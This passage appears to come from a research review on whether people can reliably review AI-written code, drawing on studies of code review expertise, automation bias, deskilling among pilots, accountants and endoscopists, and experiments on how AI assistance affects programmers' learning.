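Knowing the particular files appears to help much more. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird studied five large Microsoft projects. They asked developers which review comments had been useful, trained a program to identify useful comments, and ran it on about 1.5 million comments. When reviewers had reviewed a file before, 65% to 71% of their comments were useful, compared with 32% to 37% for first-time reviewers of the file. The share rose until about the fifth review of the same file, then levelled off at 70% to 80%.

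Having changed the file before made less difference. In the Bing project, the share of review comments that were useful was 71% for people who had changed the file and 60% for those who hadn't, but in the Exchange project the shares were 63% and 62%. People who had changed a file ten times did no better than people who had changed it once.

The study can't cleanly separate experience of editing a file from experience of reviewing it. Many Microsoft teams had new developers review code before letting them change it, so most people who had edited a file had probably reviewed it too. All of the reviewers also worked in software. The study therefore gives only limited support to the view that a reviewer needs to understand the code but not necessarily write it.

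In four of the five projects, new employees' comments became more useful during their first year and then stayed about as useful as their senior colleagues'. The new employees could presumably already program, so they probably learned mostly how the project worked and what its developers expected. A research lead would have to learn the same things about a team's training code.

The measure has a serious weakness for judging who catches errors, because it records whether a comment was useful to the person who wrote the change. A reviewer who corrected a typo and missed a wrong average would get a perfect score. Questions that reviewers asked to understand the code usually counted as not useful, and Bosu and colleagues suggest that newcomers ask more of them. The measure would therefore underrate a good research lead, who works mainly by asking such questions.

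Comments were also useful less often on files that control how a program is built, such as makefiles (53%), than on ordinary source code (70%). Bosu and colleagues think this may be because the effects of changing such files are harder to assess. The effects of changing a training run's settings are similarly hard to assess.

*Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* examined six releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and OpenStack, which runs cloud computing systems. Between 67% and 86% of developers had written none of a module's code but had helped review it. Modules with a larger share of reviewers who lacked expertise were more likely to have defects after release. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) also found a link between reviewers' expertise and software quality.

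### Knowing what to look for

A reviewer who knows the code well can still miss a fault because they were thinking about something else. *Less is More* (2022) reports an experiment in which some developers reviewed code with no special instructions and others were told to look for security problems. Two more groups got the same instruction plus a security checklist, either general or tailored to the code. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* treats the result as evidence that a reviewer's mental attitude affects whether they find a vulnerability. The checklists did not increase detection beyond the instruction alone.

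In an earlier experiment, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it when researchers warned them about it. They evidently had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. However, 60 participants still couldn't find it after the warning, so inattention wasn't their only problem.

A laboratory could apply this result with little effort. For example, it could tell someone reviewing a change to gradient accumulation to consider texts of unequal length, provided somebody knows to give that instruction. A one-line instruction like this would probably be more useful than a long list of general advice, although the checklist result comes from security reviews and may not apply to training code.

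### Time and discussion

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues tried to infer the value of careful review from later defects in Qt and two open-source image-processing systems. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component during the six months after a release, and controlled for the component's size, past defects and number of occasional authors.

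How people reviewed the changes seemed to predict defects better than whether they reviewed them. In Qt 5.0, reviewers had approved every change in 87% of the components that later had defects, compared with 90% of all components. Components where more changes merged without discussion had more defects in all three releases that the researchers could test. Reviewing faster than 200 lines an hour predicted defects in one release, and approval by the author alone predicted them in another.

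The study estimated that a typical Qt 5.0 component would have five defects after release if developers had approved their own code in at least 84% of its changes. The calculation rounds fractions up, so the model may have predicted only slightly more than four.

These results have not held up well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on the Qt data and then on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effects of review, including those of reviewers' expertise, discussion and haste, depended heavily on which other variables they kept in the model. Models that left out review fitted the data at least as well.

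A further analysis found that changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, and such files usually go on to have more. The lack of discussion could therefore predict defects without causing them. Krutauz and colleagues discussed their findings with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional measures such as past defects.

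These measures are crude, so careful review may still prevent defects. A reviewer who studies a change for three hours and finds nothing wrong can leave the same record as one who approves it without opening it. But the replication greatly weakens the 2014 result, which Bodkin and colleagues cite as evidence that participation in review predicts quality. The link between expertise and defects in Qt and OpenStack deserves similar caution because it also comes from comparing past projects, not from an experiment.

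### Automation bias

A reviewer may be less inclined to look for faults when an AI has already written or checked the code. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Spinellis describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion, for example that a mean of means is fine. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

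A developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Suppose a person working alone catches 50% of faults, an AI reviewer catches 70%, and they miss faults independently. Together they should catch 85%, because the person would find half of the 30% that the AI missed. If the person made that assumption and stopped looking for anything the AI hadn't flagged, the total would fall to 70%, the same as the AI alone.

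There is little direct evidence of how often automation bias occurs in code review. In the controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, AI reviews changed where experts focused but did not increase the number of serious faults they caught. Automation bias could have offset some benefit from the AI's comments, or the comments may not have helped with serious faults.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to test whether people read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. Participants reviewed four Python files, some with sections labelled as AI-generated. People had written all of the code, and the researchers rotated the labels so that the same section was labelled for some participants and not for others. Participants spent more time on labelled code but did not examine it more thoroughly.

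This is mild evidence that people don't automatically trust code from an AI, since they would probably have spent less time on it if they did. It also suggests that labelling a pull request as AI-written won't make its reviewer much more careful. But the participants knew that researchers were tracking their eye movements. The experiment also couldn't show whether they would catch the mistakes an AI makes, since no AI had written the code.

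Expertise might reduce automation bias, because an expert can recognise more of the machine's mistakes. Spinellis thinks junior programmers are at greater risk, since people who lack a skill often can't tell how badly they are doing. But an expert who has seen an agent get things right hundreds of times may see no reason to check again. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains from AI and the most trouble reviewing its output. It also notes that experienced developers prefer to inspect code details, while novices may rely on explanations in plain language. A novice who relies on the AI's explanation isn't checking the code itself, which can be wrong even when the explanation is correct.

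Familiarity with the project also matters. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed discussions of AI reviewers' comments that developers had left unresolved. The most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the AI had objected to a deliberate design decision. Someone new to the project would have trouble recognising such a decision and might ask for a change that broke something.

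These findings don't establish how experience affects the chance of catching an AI's errors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written pull requests, especially junior and mid-level developers.

Reviewers who feel accountable may catch more errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, and they expect comprehension audits to have a similar effect on laboratory staff. But the experiment's result depended on people feeling accountable, and adding someone's name to an approval form may not make them feel that way. Holding a reviewer accountable mainly for releasing on time could easily make them check less.

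### Falling attention in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues also measured how much reviewers write about the changes they approve. They examined 2,135 public repositories (collections of code with their histories) from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as AI-assisted if it carried a recognisable trace of an AI tool.

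By June 2026, reviewers wrote 1.44 comments per thousand changed lines on AI-assisted pull requests, or 36% of the early-2024 rate. On other pull requests they wrote 1.82, or 46% of that rate. The totals also show how the size of pull requests changed:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
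| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines in a reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, and by June 2026 they were nearly the same with and without detected AI use. Much of the drop in comments per line therefore comes from larger pull requests. AI-assisted changes were about twice as long as others and received slightly fewer comments, which is still worrying if longer changes contain more faults. At 200 lines an hour, the average reviewed AI-assisted pull request would take almost four hours to read, compared with less than two hours for an average one in early 2024.

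The gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other changes depends on how the researchers weight the projects. The table gives each pull request equal weight, so projects that merge many of them affect the rates most. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of active core contributors, the rates for June 2026 were almost identical, at 78.1% with AI and 78.2% without. The table's lower rate for AI-assisted changes probably comes mostly from projects that merge many pull requests for the size of their teams.

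None of these figures includes 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of such accounts' merged changes in early 2024, but only 20% in June 2026. The June figure was 44% among projects active throughout, so part of the drop came from a change in which projects were in the data. The researchers identified these accounts only by volume and didn't check whether AI had written their code. The accounts' share of all merged pull requests grew from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

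Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers have good reason to skip. The comment counts leave out conversations elsewhere, the summaries reviewers write at the end, and comments by AI reviewers, which might lead an author to fix problems before a person reads the change. Better code would also need fewer comments. Changes made with AI that left no recognisable trace are counted as made without it, so the two groups in 2026 may be more alike than their labels suggest. Laboratories may also review their private code differently from how public projects review theirs.

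The figures fit what developers report. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses practitioners' discussions to develop a theory that a high volume of AI-written code makes reviews shallower, which leaves developers less able to review the same code later. If familiarity helps as much as the Microsoft data suggest, a team that skims this month's changes will also be worse at catching faults in next month's.

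### When there is too much to read

Even experts who know the work and want to check it can run out of time. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. The researchers had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but that part may not be typical of the rest. They say they lack the time, and for some results perhaps the ability, to decide which to trust.

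A survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom found that, of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. This checking makes AI's productivity gains smaller than they appear, but a laboratory that never spends the saved time on checking will build up a backlog or approve work that nobody has read.

Suppose a reviewer has 10 hours for code that would take 40 hours to read properly. They can read all of it four times as fast, or choose a quarter and read it carefully. Reading everything quickly may catch obvious faults, but it is easy to miss an averaging error in gradient accumulation that way. Reading a quarter carefully works well only if the reviewer can tell which quarter is risky, and someone who knows the code will usually choose better.

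### An experiment on machine learning code

Familiarity with the code and knowing what to look for are the best-supported predictors. Time and discussion probably matter, but the statistics on later defects are too unstable to show how much. General experience has the least support, at least among people who already do this kind of work. An experiment on machine learning code could test skill, familiarity and time together.

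Researchers could recruit 40 engineers who still write training code and 40 research leads who understand it but no longer write it. Before the test, a random half of each group would spend two weeks with the team whose code they will review, and would review its main files at least five times. The other half would see the code for the first time during the test. Half of each of these four groups would get enough time to read 200 lines an hour, and the rest would get a quarter of that time, making eight groups of ten people.

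Everyone would review the same 12 pull requests, with the logs and data samples. Six would contain a silent fault that engineers had once introduced by accident and later fixed, such as a wrong average, leaked test data or a changed parser. Reviewers would get credit for catching a fault only if they said what was wrong. The researchers would also count how often each person rejected a sound change, because a reviewer who objects to everything is not much use.

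Eighty people would be enough to detect a fairly large effect. Suppose those who knew the code caught 60% of the faults and those who didn't caught 45%. Each half of the participants would make 40 × 6 = 240 decisions about faulty changes. If the decisions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.60 × 0.40 / 240 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 240), or 4.5 percentage points. But each person's decisions would probably be correlated, because good reviewers would tend to catch several faults. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance would double (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2) and the standard error would rise to 6.4 points. The 15-point difference would still be about 2.4 standard errors. The experiment would be much less informative about how factors interact, such as whether extra time helps only people who know the code, because the standard error would be twice as large.

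If engineers caught more faults than research leads when both knew the code and had enough time, that would support the strict view. If leads who knew the code did as well as engineers who knew it, and better than engineers who didn't, that would support the view that understanding is enough. If time made the biggest difference, a laboratory could gain more by giving each reviewer less code than by looking for better reviewers. The comparison between engineers and leads would need the most caution, because researchers can randomly assign review time and familiarity with the code, but not careers. The results also wouldn't show how well people catch flaws that an AI has deliberately hidden.

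The researchers could measure automation bias by adding an AI reviewer's comments to some of the faulty pull requests. The comments would mention a minor problem but not the serious fault. Some participants would see a change with the comments, and others would see the same change without them. If participants caught fewer serious faults with the comments, the drop would show how much they had relied on the AI to mention any serious fault. To test whether accountability makes that drop smaller, the researchers could tell a random half of the participants that they would have to defend their decisions in person afterwards.

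## Whether experienced people lose the ability to check

Most of the people who now check AI's engineering learned to do that engineering by hand, and many have since largely stopped. They may be subject to deskilling, which means losing a skill because a machine now does the task. Testing them once can't show whether they are getting worse. People worried about deskilling long before coding agents existed, so most of the evidence is about pilots, accountants and doctors.

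### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of deskilling is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial control rooms. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

By that time something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice than one who runs the plant by hand. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing what happens, but an operator who mostly watches does little of either.

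Experienced operators could move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched the plant for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. Such an operator would also have trouble telling whether an odd reading came from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. An engineer who steps in to fix a training run could have the same difficulty. If they change the learning rate and the loss jumps, they need a feel for such runs to guess whether they chose a bad rate or the data is corrupt.

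Even a skilled operator needs up-to-date knowledge of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this, and neither can a reviewer who hasn't looked at a training run for three weeks and has to decide immediately whether to stop it.

An automatic controller can also hide a failure by compensating for it for as long as it can, so the operator sees normal readings until it is too late. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent's code instead hides the error when it fills in a default value for a missing setting.

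Bainbridge's argument about practice applies to code review better than the argument about attention. Bainbridge cites research showing that people can concentrate for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens, but a reviewer can read at their own pace and run the program again. A reviewer also relies on knowledge that fades without use, though Bainbridge's paper doesn't measure how quickly it fades.

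### What pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots are a good test of the argument, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend much of their careers supervising computers. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation taken away. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out the next step of the route.

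The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot which way to steer) turned off. When they flew an arrival with both off, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in seven of 48 cases, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be chance. They did worst with partial automation. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand with some automatic help, but in only two of 32 without that help.

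The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight and working out what was wrong:

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who got it wrong |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning a landing | 6 of 16 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Diagnose a faulty altimeter | 3 of 16 |
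| Diagnose a faulty heading indicator | 7 of 16 |

Only one pilot navigated the whole route without a significant error. The others mostly remembered how to work the equipment, but they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

When instruments failed, nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But five didn't compare the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and six didn't compare the faulty heading indicator with the others. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until a stall warning went off. Only five responded to the first warning by adding thrust. Similarly, a reviewer could mention an odd loss curve but never compare it with the logs that would explain it.

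Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't show that anyone had got worse. The pilots all said they had trained thoroughly with radio beacons, but nobody had recorded how well they once used them. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite, researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills, but their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots still supervise the aircraft, and supervising may preserve more of the skill.

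Casner and colleagues think that pilots who habitually stop following the flight management computer's work may lose the ability to do it themselves. During the simulator sessions, a researcher asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were on something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when they used the computer and 5% when they didn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With 16 pilots, though, the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8, and the pilots might have made those errors because they weren't concentrating that day rather than because they had lost the skill.

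### Accountants who lost their software

Aviation researchers had to take away the automation to see what pilots could do without it. A northern European accounting firm unintentionally created the same test when it took away its own automation. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of the firm, is based on interviews with 16 people, most of whom worked there. Some were interviewed several times.

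In 2008 the firm began using software to calculate how much value its clients' buildings, machines and other fixed assets lost each year. National rules complicate the calculation because the figures for the accounts can differ from those for tax. The software worked reliably for seven years. Then, to simplify the firm's IT, managers replaced it with a general accounting system that didn't have this function, so the accountants had to do the calculations in spreadsheets.

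Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures, which the old software had done automatically. One accountant admitted they had hardly known the step existed. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to trace the missing amounts.

The software could show how it calculated its results, but the accountants had rarely used this feature. They had submitted its reports to the tax agency without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people rely on the software, pay less attention to the task and forget how to do it, so the task seems harder and they rely on the software even more. Managers had little reason to intervene, because the work was fast and correct.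 The head of the unit was surprised when an accountant, asked where certain numbers came from, could answer only that they came from the software's report.

This is good evidence that an organisation can lose an ability without noticing, since the errors were real and outsiders found them. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because the researchers relied on people's memories and didn't test anyone's skill. Two of the accountants had joined the unit around the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points of the rules, so they had less skill to lose. The employee responsible for knowing the rules also left soon after the change.

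The accountants did recover. They took courses, studied the old records to work out what the software had done, and were clearly improving by mid-2017. But they had those records, and consultants who understood the software. If an agent wrote a laboratory's training code and nobody understood it, the laboratory might have no one to ask for help.

### Detecting growths without AI

Colonoscopy resembles code review in that the doctor looks for something that may not be there and usually doesn't find out after missing it. The doctor, called an endoscopist, uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

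*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen, but the centres switched it off on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Every endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

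Other explanations are possible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed. The median age was 62 before and 59 after, and the share of women fell from 62% to 55%. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but the patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them.

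Zhou also objects that the study has no withdrawal times. Endoscopists do most of their inspecting while they withdraw the instrument, and they may have had less time for it in the second period. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in that period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see people from the waiting list. Endoscopists who hurried would find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

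The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Their detection rate was only 25.3%, lower than before the centres had AI, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The endoscopists may have relied on the AI so much that its help didn't make up for their reduced attention. But fewer adenomas among the later patients, or rushing by the endoscopists, could also explain the result.

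Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the study's secondary outcomes, which did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The fall in the average was not significant because the average is a noisier measure. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, but these are so rare that the data can't rule out a drop of nearly half.

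Two other studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after, a difference well within chance. Three improved and three got worse. The confidence interval includes a drop of about five percentage points, so the study makes a large loss unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one.

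The Norwegian endoscopists took the final test after they had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on some days and not others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss might appear during the period of AI use and fade afterwards. If so, the cause may be a change in attention more than a loss of skill. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

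*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports a three-year Japanese study with 4,712 matched patients, in which detection without AI did not decline either. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the examinations without AI. The AI might have been distracting them with small growths, which would be a problem with using it rather than a decline in their unaided skill.

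The medical evidence therefore doesn't establish deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on the question, the Polish one. But the Norwegian and Japanese results offer little reassurance about engineers, because those endoscopists still guided the camera and looked at every image themselves, with or without AI. An engineer who delegates a change to an agent may not look at the code at all.

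### What engineers say and what researchers have measured

There is plenty of testimony from AI laboratories but almost no measurement. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote in 2026 about barely looking at raw code, but he may still be able to read it as well as he ever did. His colleague roon's remark about relying on one copy of a model to read another's output is more worrying, but it could mean that there is too much code to read rather than that people have forgotten how.

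Anthropic studied its own staff in late 2025 and noted, much as Bainbridge had, that people need the same skills to supervise Claude that they may lose by delegating to it. This is a reasonable worry from people who know the work, but it is not a test of whether they can still find a fault.

Engineers outside the laboratories report a similar change in their work. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people completed both surveys. Of the participants, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Their work had shifted somewhat towards verification. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes.

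Following the same people is better than asking once, but six months is a short time, and the questionnaires recorded perceptions. The survey also asked how people thought AI had affected their skills, but the paper doesn't report the answers, and engineers may be poor judges of this anyway. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI but estimated that it had made them 20% faster. People who misjudge their speed that badly could easily fail to notice that they were missing more faults. The accountants hadn't noticed what they had forgotten until the software was gone.

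The fall in review comments in open-source AI projects doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show how many faults reviewers would find if they read carefully.

### The case that skills move

Losing a skill doesn't matter if nobody needs it any more. Programmers who stopped reading machine code went on to build much larger programs. On this view, engineers are forgetting commands and syntax but gaining practice at setting goals, comparing results and spotting bad experiments.

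Margondai and colleagues collect evidence from earlier technologies that partly supports this. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Another review, of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Hardly anyone now thinks that literacy has made people less intelligent, though Plato worried that writing would weaken their memories. However, people who habitually relied on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined more steeply over three years.

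These comparisons are reassuring about people's minds in general, but they provide little evidence about professional checking. The classroom studies involved students who were still learning mathematics, not experts who had stopped doing it. Healthier older people may also be more likely to use technology in the first place. More importantly, a calculator is almost never wrong, so its user seldom needs to redo the sum by hand, whereas a reviewer is needed because the agent is sometimes wrong.

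Margondai and colleagues also suggest that this time might be different because generative AI can take over composing the work itself, while earlier tools mostly took over storage and calculation. They treat this as a hypothesis with limited support, which seems right.

A better argument for the optimistic view is that supervising is a form of practice. Bainbridge's operators mostly watched dials, but an engineer who corrects an agent ten times a day keeps using their knowledge. To improve, though, people also need to find out whether their judgements were right. An engineer soon learns that something is wrong with a program when it crashes, but a reviewer who approves code that calculates the wrong average may never hear about it. They could check code every day for years without getting better at catching that kind of fault.

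What the engineer corrects also matters. Someone who only tells an agent that the result looks wrong and asks it to try again practises recognising bad results, but not diagnosing them. That may be enough for a research lead, who needs to know when to be suspicious, but not for the person who has to repair the run.

### Which parts of checking are likeliest to fade

Experienced people will probably lose their knowledge of the team's current code first, because agents can change it faster than people can keep up. This would be a serious loss, since reviewers who know the code tend to make more useful comments.

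Diagnosis is probably the next skill to fade. Many of the pilots noticed a failure but then didn't cross-check their instruments or work out the cause. An engineer who always hands a crash back to the agent gets no practice at diagnosing it. The ability to notice a missing step may fade too, as it did among the accountants, because the agent usually includes the step and nobody has to think about it.

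General principles should last longer. Someone who understands why a mean of means can be wrong is unlikely to forget it in a year, though they may stop thinking of it while they read. They may also keep well-practised routines, such as opening a log or starting a test run, much as most of the pilots could still tune in a beacon. But the most reassuring result from aviation was that pilots kept their ability to control the plane by hand. Code review has no obvious equivalent of that skill, because nearly all of it is the kind of thinking the pilots did worst at.

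These are guesses from other fields. To find out, a laboratory could test the same engineers every three months without AI. In each test, they would look for silent faults in two places: their team's current code, and a small unfamiliar program that everyone has just had an hour to study. Different patterns would suggest different problems:

| Result after a year | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
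| Scores fall on both programs | General skill has faded |
| Scores fall only on the team's code | The engineers no longer know the program well |
| Scores fall but recover after a day or two of practice | The skill is rusty, not lost |
| Scores fall only when engineers choose their own pace | They are hurrying |

The tests would need a comparison group that still writes some code by hand, because scores could also change if the faults got harder or the engineers got more used to the test. Suppose each group has 50 engineers and each engineer looks for ten faults per test, for a total of 500 decisions per group. If engineers find about 60% of the faults, the standard error of a group's score is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The comparison uses four such scores, one for each group at the start and at the end, so its standard error is about twice as large, or 4.4 points.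 If the scores of the engineers who stopped writing code fell ten points more than the other group's, the difference would be about 2.3 standard errors, which would be fairly good evidence of a loss.

The researchers should also ask the engineers how many faults they think they found. If the engineers' scores fell while their estimates stayed the same, a laboratory would know not to rely on its staff to report that they were losing the ability to check.

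Taking the tests is also practice, which could hide the decline they are meant to measure. The researchers could therefore test some engineers only at the start and end of the year. If these engineers ended up worse at checking than those tested every three months, even a few hours of unaided checking would seem to help.

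## Whether newcomers can learn to check, and what keeps the skill alive

Someone who joins a laboratory in 2026 may never write a training program by hand. The issue for them is skill formation, or learning to check for the first time, rather than losing an ability they once had. Even a laboratory that kept all its experienced reviewers in practice would need newcomers to replace them as they left.

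### An experiment with a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does one job while it waits for another, such as a download, to finish. After a warm-up without AI, participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that ticks while other functions run, and then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked.

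Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested debugging, code reading and understanding of the concepts behind the library, the skills Shen and Tamkin considered most relevant to overseeing AI-written code.

In Anthropic's summary of the research, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), so if the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance, although four people in the other group ran out of time and nobody in the AI group did.

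The groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more to debug. Those people typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, someone who passed Trio the result of calling a function instead of the function itself had to learn how Trio starts a task before the program would run. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors, and the researchers hadn't planned to compare question types.

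They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
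| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for mistakes | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The study doesn't show that newcomers will be fine if they ask good questions, because the researchers randomised only access to the AI, and participants chose how to use it. A programmer who already half understands asynchronous code can ask a good question about it, while someone who is lost is more likely to paste in an error message and ask for a fix. Their scores might have differed just as much if they had swapped methods. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI, but they may have been strong programmers who would have scored 80% without it. The groups are also tiny, and the top score is the average of two people.

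The whole session took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect today's agents to reduce learning further, because they require even less of the user than a chat assistant does. The quiz tested knowledge of a library, and someone could do well on it and still miss a fault in a colleague's pull request. The participants weren't new to programming. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when competent programmers learn something unfamiliar, but it didn't test people who had never programmed.

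### Agents, delayed tests and longer studies

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with an agent. They had 54 computer science students build a web game resembling noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

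Agent users who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on those questions, compared with 62% for those whose changes were accepted automatically when they typed the next request. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. This is the most direct evidence that people learn less about code by reviewing an agent's work than by writing code themselves, but it is weak. Only seven people reviewed file by file, and they had done better on the background test. The questions also relied partly on memory, whereas a real reviewer can open the code.

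The loss can last at least two days. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 students three small programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or web search. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on their code and the search users 69%. On questions about the tasks, the ChatGPT users scored 41% immediately and 39% after 48 hours, while the search users scored 53% and 52%.

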